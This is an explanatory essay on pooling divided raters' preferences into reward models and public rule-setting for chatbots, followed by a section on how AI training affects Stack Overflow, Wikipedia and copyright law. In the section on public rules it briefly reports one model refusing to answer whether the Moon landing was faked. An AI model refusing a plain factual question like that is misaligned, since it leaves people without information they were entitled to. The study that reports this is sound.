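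A developer can also build a voting rule into the training loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs losses that approximate Copeland and another rule, Kemeny, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. The Copeland version needs a penalty on large differences between scores, because otherwise training would push the winner's score up without limit. The paper tests the losses on artificial data, which is good evidence that the mathematics works but not that the losses improve chatbots.

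The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of A and B should not depend on whether C is available. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny methods all violate it.

### Can one score serve divided raters?

Arrow's theorem is sometimes taken to mean that reward models cannot work when people disagree. The argument has four premises:

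1. Raters have consistent preferences that differ because of their values.
2. Majorities formed from consistent preferences can run in a circle.
3. A single score for each answer always produces a ranking, which cannot run in a circle.
4. A model trained on scores that misrepresent the raters will serve them badly.

The second premise is true. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Such cycles may be rare in practice. If people disagree only about how blunt an answer should be, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal bluntness, majorities cannot form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof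 that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, but the proof concerns general preferences rather than preferences along a single scale.

The third premise follows from arithmetic. To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley-Terry model needs a difference of log 2, or about 0.69, between two scores. The cycle requires three such differences, totalling 2.08, but r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero. Dong and colleagues also cite a finding that RLHF follows majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. This may not help much if the reward model learns from many similar prompts, since different people's labels could still conflict.

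The fourth premise is the weakest. In the cycle above, every answer has an average win rate of 50 percent, so all three get the same score, and training does not change the model's starting mixture of answers. The scores no longer show which answer beats which, but the model's behaviour is not necessarily bad, because keeping the same mixture is a defensible response to a perfectly balanced disagreement. In the piano example, which has no cycle, any method that gives every parent the same answer will disappoint somebody.

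The score also depends on the prompt. If the parent writes "just tell me what you'd do", most of the 45 might accept A. So the argument is much more persuasive against giving one answer to people whose prompts leave out something important about them than against scores in general.

A more detailed reward model can reveal conflict that a simpler one hides. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into a part that comes from treating different answers as the same and a part that comes from preferences that no set of scores could fit. As the model distinguishes more answers, the first part shrinks, but the second can grow because more cycles become visible. In tests on ratings of jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, the combined loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In principle, a more detailed model could ignore the extra distinctions and do no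 worse, so some of this effect may come from how the team fitted or restricted the scores.

### What comparisons leave out

The Borda theorem assumes that the data are complete and that each score can be set independently. In practice, raters see a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and the reward model scores all of them with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

This can override even a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model judged answers only by length, and every rater ranked four answers in the order 500 words, 300 words, 100 words and 110 words. The longer answer wins five of the six comparisons, so the best fit rewards length. The model then scores the 110-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every rater preferred the 100-word answer. Real reward models use far more information than length, but Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such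 failures can occur in linear reward models and in some more complex ones. Weighting the comparisons differently can prevent these failures, according to work that Dong and colleagues cite.

Comparisons also leave out how strong each preference is. Suppose each of the 55 raters who prefer A would gain 0.1 from it, on a scale from 0 to 1, while each of the other 45 would gain 0.9 from B. B would then do more good in total, 40.5 compared with 5.5. If the strengths were reversed, A would do more good, but the votes would be the same.

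Researchers measure the possible harm by distortion, which is the best possible policy's average benefit divided by the chosen policy's, in the worst case that fits the data. Distortion depends on η, a measure of how reliably raters pick the answer that benefits them more. At η = 10, a rater who would gain 0.1 more from one answer picks it 73 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, the Borda winner's distortion is at least about η and at most some multiple of η². With one comparison per rater, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. At η = 10, these formulas suggest that the Borda winner could provide only a tenth of the possible benefit, and the best rule only a fifth. These are worst-case figures and are a poor guide to typical losses.

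Collecting a second comparison from each rater would help, because one comparison per person cannot distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

With that information, a developer could, for example, maximise the product of people's benefits instead of their average. Suppose one answer gives everyone a benefit of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the benefits of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the product rule would choose the first.

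### Alternatives to a single reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In the piano example, A would have many high scores and many low ones, so the developer could see the split. In experiments with chatbots, this method revealed hidden context and made models significantly harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). But the developer still has to decide what to do when the range is wide. Choosing the answer with the best low-end scores avoids answers that some people would dislike, even if others would love them.

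Nash learning from human feedback does without scores. It looks for a policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

choose π to maximise the lowest value, over all π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In practice, the model trains against answers from versions of itself. In the balanced cycle, the ideal solution gives each answer a third of the time. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, this solution achieves the lowest possible distortion, about η/2.

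Nash learning has a smaller advantage when there is a clear majority. In the piano example, A beats every alternative, so the ideal solution always gives A, and the 45 raters who prefer B never get B. Nash learning therefore preserves variety when majorities conflict with one another, but not when a minority loses consistently. Adding near-copies of an alternative can also change the result, although adding exact copies doesn't.

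Another approach is to train several reward models, one for each group of raters with similar preferences. The chatbot can then offer several answers, use the reward model that best matches a user's stated preferences, or pick a reward model at random. Somebody has to define the groups, and people in small groups may still be badly served.

Personalisation goes further and estimates each user's preferences from a handful of choices. Since no one provides enough data to train a separate reward model, these methods describe each person as a combination of a few common patterns of preference. The parent who wants advice gets A, and the one who wants to think it through gets B. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also works poorly when an answer affects other people, since a user's preference is not a good reason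 to help them harass a neighbour.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of this work has appeared only in preprints and is not settled practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) adds that when developers build fairness conditions into training as penalties, the conditions may fail without anyone noticing. A developer who adopts one of these methods should therefore test the finished model for the property the method is meant to provide.

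### Asking the public for rules

A developer can ask people what rules a model should follow, instead of inferring their values from choices between answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, did this with 1,002 American adults chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. The study excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

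Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own, and together they cast 38,252 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the team reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a written principle could not achieve. A program then divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the team calculated

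group-aware consensus = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree)

and kept those above about 0.72. Suppose group 1 is four times as large as group 2. A statement with 90 percent support in group 1 and 82 percent in group 2 scores 0.74 and passes. One with 98 percent and 50 percent scores 0.49 and fails, although both have the support of 88 percent of participants overall. This protects the smaller group from rules it dislikes, but it also means that the smaller group can block a rule that nearly everyone else wants.

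The team merged statements that expressed the same idea, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. About half of the resulting ideas also appeared in Anthropic's list of principles. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on being easy to understand, including for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two did about equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. Raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. This well-controlled experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. However, the team had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles.

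For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

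OpenAI's staff and a model separately drafted changes to the rules to close these gaps. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the drafts reflected their views. The public therefore had influence over the rules but no vote on them. The company had some reason to keep the final decision, because participants judged one conversation at a time and could not see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged that using so much automation might make the process less legitimate.

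### When pooling helps and when it makes answers bland

If raters share one ranking and differ only through noise, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the choice between these rules hardly matters. With enough data, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Nash learning all choose the same best answer. Pooling also satisfies the combination condition most clearly in this case, since raters' mistakes can cancel out, as in the jury theorem. For example, a hundred people checking which of two summaries matches a document can be more accurate together than nearly any of them alone.

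When raters differ in their values, pooling has no errors to cancel. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. Critics say that this rewards blandness. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's study with the same participants, gives examples of how this can happen. Participants wrote and rated criteria for good answers. For each prompt, the team kept the full list of criteria and made a shorter list of at most four highly rated criteria that did not conflict.

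One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full list included a request to leave out religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. The short list included neither, but it did include a request for a neutral tone. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full list included a criterion about taking a clear side and others about presenting both sides. The short list included a criterion about giving the pros and cons, but none about taking a side.

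When Hitzig and colleagues used the pooled criteria to score new answers, the scores still predicted individual raters' choices a little over 60 percent of the time and matched the crowd's overall order for about 75 percent of pairs. They calculated this order by averaging each answer's position in people's rankings, which is another way to calculate a Borda count. Averages are easier to predict partly because averaging removes noise, but it also removes real differences between people, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

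Public rules can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on the public's principles matched the political opinions of every group of Americans 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's principles. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. But when asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public may have wanted a model that declines to take sides on politics, in which case its blandness there could be a success.

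It's harder to defend when people want something distinctive. Suppose 100 raters compare four short stories, one experimental and three conventional. Forty put the experimental story first. The other 60 put it last and split their first places evenly among the conventional stories. The experimental story has twice as many first places as any other, but it loses to each of them by 60 to 40. Borda and Copeland both rank it last, and Nash learning would never choose it. Changing the voting rule doesn't help the 40 readers who prefer it, because they need a model that can give different people different stories.

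Developers could collect judgements of accuracy and of taste separately. For a story set in Victorian London, raters could check whether the Underground had opened by the time the story takes place, and the developer could pool their answers. The same raters could also say which of two stories they enjoyed more, which would help the developer learn what different readers like. This would take raters more time, and some labels would be hard to classify, because a reader who dislikes a story may also judge its facts more harshly.

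## Return: who benefits from the corpus and who keeps it supplied

Suppose a programmer has spent ten years answering questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site about software, and developers have trained language models on her answers. She could get five things in return: use of the models (access), money (payment), her name or a link beside model outputs that draw on her work (credit), a say in how others use her work (control), and help keeping the site running (upkeep).

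She may get some of these without the others. She can probably use a chatbot for free, so she has access. OpenAI made its 2024 agreement with the company that runs Stack Overflow, not with the people who write on the site. Her answers carry an open licence that requires credit, but nobody can reliably tell which chatbot replies draw on them.

### Does use deplete the supply?

Copying her answers does not use them up, but the supply of new ones can shrink if readers stop visiting, owners block crawlers, or writers see less reason to contribute. Using the corpus therefore depletes it only if that use reduces the supply of new text.

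Websites have long let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent readers back. Cloudflare reported that in June 2025 Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI about 1,700 and Anthropic about 73,000. These ratios probably overstate the gap, because clicks from a chatbot's app often carry no record of their source. A ratio can also rise because a company crawls more, even if no site loses readers. Cloudflare has an interest in the comparison because it sells a service that charges crawlers.

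Studies of individual sites are better evidence. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four sites where ChatGPT was less likely to replace people. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, where most users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did poorly at the time. If all five sites would otherwise have followed their earlier trends, any extra fall in posts on Stack Overflow is due to ChatGPT.

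The estimated effect averaged 16 percent over the first six months and reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5 to 25 percent for the average. New posts received about as many votes as before, so ChatGPT had not replaced only the worst ones. But weekly posts on the site had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022.

By November 2025, Stack Overflow had about 80 percent fewer questions than its earlier trend predicted, according to Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They had no comparison sites for this figure, so it may include losses unrelated to AI. They also used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions, and the share graded as advanced rose from 15 to 53.8 percent.

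If the 80 percent fall applies to Python, the number of advanced questions fell too. People asked 20 questions for every 100 that the trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 were advanced, a little over a quarter fewer than the 15 or so expected without the change. Basic questions fell from about 33 to about 1.

Reddit has fared better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with other communities on the site, and ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent after ChatGPT's launch. Depletion is therefore a risk for some sites, but a chatbot that can answer the same questions doesn't always cause it.

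### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

The best evidence on Wikipedia concerns its readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google gave them to all American users in May 2024 but did not make them standard in the European Union until early 2025. The study compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the same articles in German, then repeats the comparison with French.

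Visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German edition and 4.82 percent relative to the French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers account for the whole effect, their visits fell by 12 to 14 percent. The comparison rules out causes that affected all three languages equally, but not other changes in 2024 that affected mainly English readers.

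The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views from March to August 2025 were 8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. There is no comparison group, so AI's effect can't be separated from other causes. Crawlers and other bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, and the foundation has to pay for the servers.

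The foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. There is some evidence of this for editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) found that new, popular articles whose content overlapped with ChatGPT's answers lost more views and edits than articles with little overlap. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence on edits as weaker than the evidence on views.

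### An argument that AI improves the supply

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024) that AI can make people contribute more valuable answers. In his model, a site shows each question to one randomly chosen contributor at a time. Answering costs her C + cᵢ, where C is the difficulty for everyone and cᵢ is her own extra cost. She gains αV if anyone answers, because she likes the answer to exist. If she answers herself, she also gains a private reward u, such as reputation.

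She can also leave the question to someone else. The benefit then arrives later, and each round of waiting multiplies it by δ, a number below 1. She answers if her extra cost is no higher than a threshold ĉ, at which answering and waiting are equally attractive:

αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV · δF / (1 − δ(1 − F))

Here F is the chance that the next contributor will answer. If AI answers every question whose extra cost is below c, people are left with those between c and ĉ, so F falls. Waiting for someone else to answer then becomes less attractive, so ĉ rises.

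For example, suppose extra costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with αV = 1, δ = 0.9 and u just large enough to cover C. The threshold is about 0.28 without AI. If AI answers every question up to 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.38, so people and AI together answer harder questions than people did alone. But people now answer only those from 0.2 to 0.38, a range more than a third narrower than before.

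This result holds only if AI answers the easiest questions first, at little or no cost, quickly and about as well as people do. It also requires users to take the remaining questions to the public site and contributors to stay as motivated as before. The model uses one scale for how hard a question is for AI and how burdensome it is for a particular person to answer, although the two can differ. Gans notes that an advertising-funded site might lose too much income to stay open, and that people might dislike giving training data to commercial AI companies. Paying contributors helps less than one might expect, because higher pay also makes other people more likely to answer, which gives each person more reason to wait.

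The share of hard questions on Stack Overflow has grown, which fits Gans's prediction, but their number has fallen, which does not fit his more optimistic conclusion that the stock of training data grows. This does not directly refute him, because he models people's willingness to answer, while Han and colleagues counted questions. AI may also now solve many hard problems, in which case users still get help but the solutions stay in private conversations. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from those.

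### Training on model output

If people publish less, developers could fill the gap with model-written text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval building with an unrelated list of jackrabbits.

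Rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a local custom, and each new model trains on 1,000 pages written by the previous one. Even if each of those pages still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the custom, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them does, in which case later models have no way to learn about it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that developers normally keep their old data. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds some error. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If developers keep everything, the newest data are only 1/n of the total and add 1/n² as much error, so the total can never exceed

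1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. Their experiments with small language models also showed that keeping the original data prevented the decline.

In a later paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved for simplified models that even 1 percent of synthetic data can stop a larger corpus from improving the results. But the rephrased pages that Kang and colleagues tested did help, at least over a single generation. Keeping human text seems to prevent most of the damage, but it cannot replace new contributions, because answers from 2022 won't explain a fault in software released last month.

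### What companies have paid for

In July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, the largest known copyright recovery. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and rights holders have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to AP (2026). The lawyers receive $101.6 million, or about $210 per book, and authors and publishers share the rest. About 350 authors opted out, some of them expecting to win more on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026).

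The settlement pays for piracy, not training, because Judge William Alsup had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was lawful but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Under his reasoning, a developer could buy one copy of each book, scan it, train on it and owe the author nothing more. The payment is therefore weak support for the idea that contributors have a right to a share of a model's earnings. The judge who approved the settlement overruled some authors' objections that it was too small or wrongly left out some copyright owners, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

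Licensing deals do pay for continuing use, but the money goes mostly to companies that control large archives. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. That agreement is with Reddit, not the people who wrote the posts. Reddit may also have gained from being credited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments in Reddit communities increased after AI Overviews appeared, perhaps because the summaries often link to the site. Prominent links can therefore help keep a site supplied with new contributions, although Wikipedia lost visits despite being among the most cited sources.

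### The courts at the end of 2026

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. No appeals court has yet applied these factors to training a generative model.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first appeals ruling on AI training. A start-up called ROSS had trained a search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a competing legal research service, and the court decided that this was not fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that ROSS could have used the decisions themselves, which are freely available. The court distinguished generative AI from ROSS's tool, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots is fair use.

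The ruling still matters to chatbot developers because the court counted the loss of possible licence fees for training data as harm. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contrasts this with two California rulings from 2025. Alsup and Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard a case against Meta, both refused to count such fees. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if entitled to charge one, which is what the court has to decide. He ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that a fair use defence could fail if a model floods the market with competing works, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

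The largest pending case combines lawsuits by authors, *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 4 December, another appeals court, the Second Circuit, revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). This information can include an author's name, so the claims concern credit as well as payment.

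In the European Union, AI companies have a stronger legal basis for training models than for using news articles in chatbots' answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice in November that an exception for text and data mining generally permits training, unless the rights holder opts out. But an answer may infringe a publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses an article's wording and makes the original unnecessary, or if the chatbot got around a paywall, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. The court usually follows such advice and will rule in the coming months, according to Landauro and Foo's *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

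Even after a ruling for publishers, AI companies could still use the facts in their articles, because copyright protects wording rather than facts. If a newspaper spent six months establishing that a bridge is unsafe, a chatbot could report the finding in its own words and take most of the article's readers without infringing copyright.

### Proposals for a better exchange

Free use would let developers train without a licence. According to Head Topics' *Americans don’t have to choose between our AI future and ripping off*, an opinion article that opposes free use, the US Justice Department supports it, arguing that fees would raise costs, make it harder for small companies to compete and weaken American leadership in AI. The article replies that the largest developers are among those best able to pay. Free use would also help researchers who could never clear the rights to millions of works.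 A more serious problem is that it contributes nothing to the upkeep of sources, and the losses on Stack Overflow suggest that some need it.

Under collective licensing, one organisation negotiates for many rights holders and divides the fees, as music societies do. This would spare developers from making many separate agreements. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). But each share could be tiny. Dividing $1.5 billion equally among the 3.9 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would give about 38 cents per document, and attribution methods are too unreliable to divide the money by each document's contribution instead.

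Markets for licences also tend to favour big publishers, a criticism that Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs Scarcity* makes of proposals to charge crawlers for access. Wikipedia's editors would gain little, since their licence already permits reuse. Publishers can't easily enforce their rights without knowing what a developer used, so the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), which favours voluntary licences, also calls for more transparency.

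A levy is a charge set by law, perhaps on AI companies' revenue. Many European countries already impose one on devices that people use to copy music and films. A levy could fund open sites without tracing individual answers, which makes it the best match for the losses described above. But someone would have to decide which sites deserve the money, and a government might favour friendly newspapers. European law could also be an obstacle. *Meta loses EU court fight over payments to news publishers* (Foo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Court of Justice accepted Italian rules on compensation for publishers, but only as payment for permission to use their articles. A general levy might need a different legal basis.

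Commons governance would give communities more control over how others use what they make. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026), written for the non-profits Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, describes two threats. AI companies lock up data through exclusive deals ("extractive enclosure"), and publishers defend themselves with blocks, lawsuits and licences ("defensive enclosure"). Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear that large developers and rights holders will reach an arrangement that suits both and shuts out everyone else.

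Creative Commons' *Sharing in the Age of AI* argues that the people who create and maintain data should set the rules for its use, and that those who benefit most should give something back. The organisation's planned CC signals would let people express preferences that fall between full permission and refusal. This approach addresses both control and upkeep, whereas a licence fee may never reach the people who maintain a site. Enforcement is the main difficulty. Creative Commons accepts that copyright alone is not enough, and Macpherson and Tumadóttir note that several existing signals have had little uptake. Stack Overflow's contributors might also disagree about the terms, and someone would have to decide for all of them.

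Developers could instead publish their models and corpora, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3. Anyone, including the people whose work went into them, could then use, study and adapt them, and nobody would need to calculate individual shares. But the paradox of open applies here too, since the companies with the most computing power may gain most. The researcher Nick Vincent warns that one group's decision to share can also weaken another's bargaining position. An open model can draw readers away from Stack Overflow just as a closed one can, so the site would still need money and people willing to answer questions.
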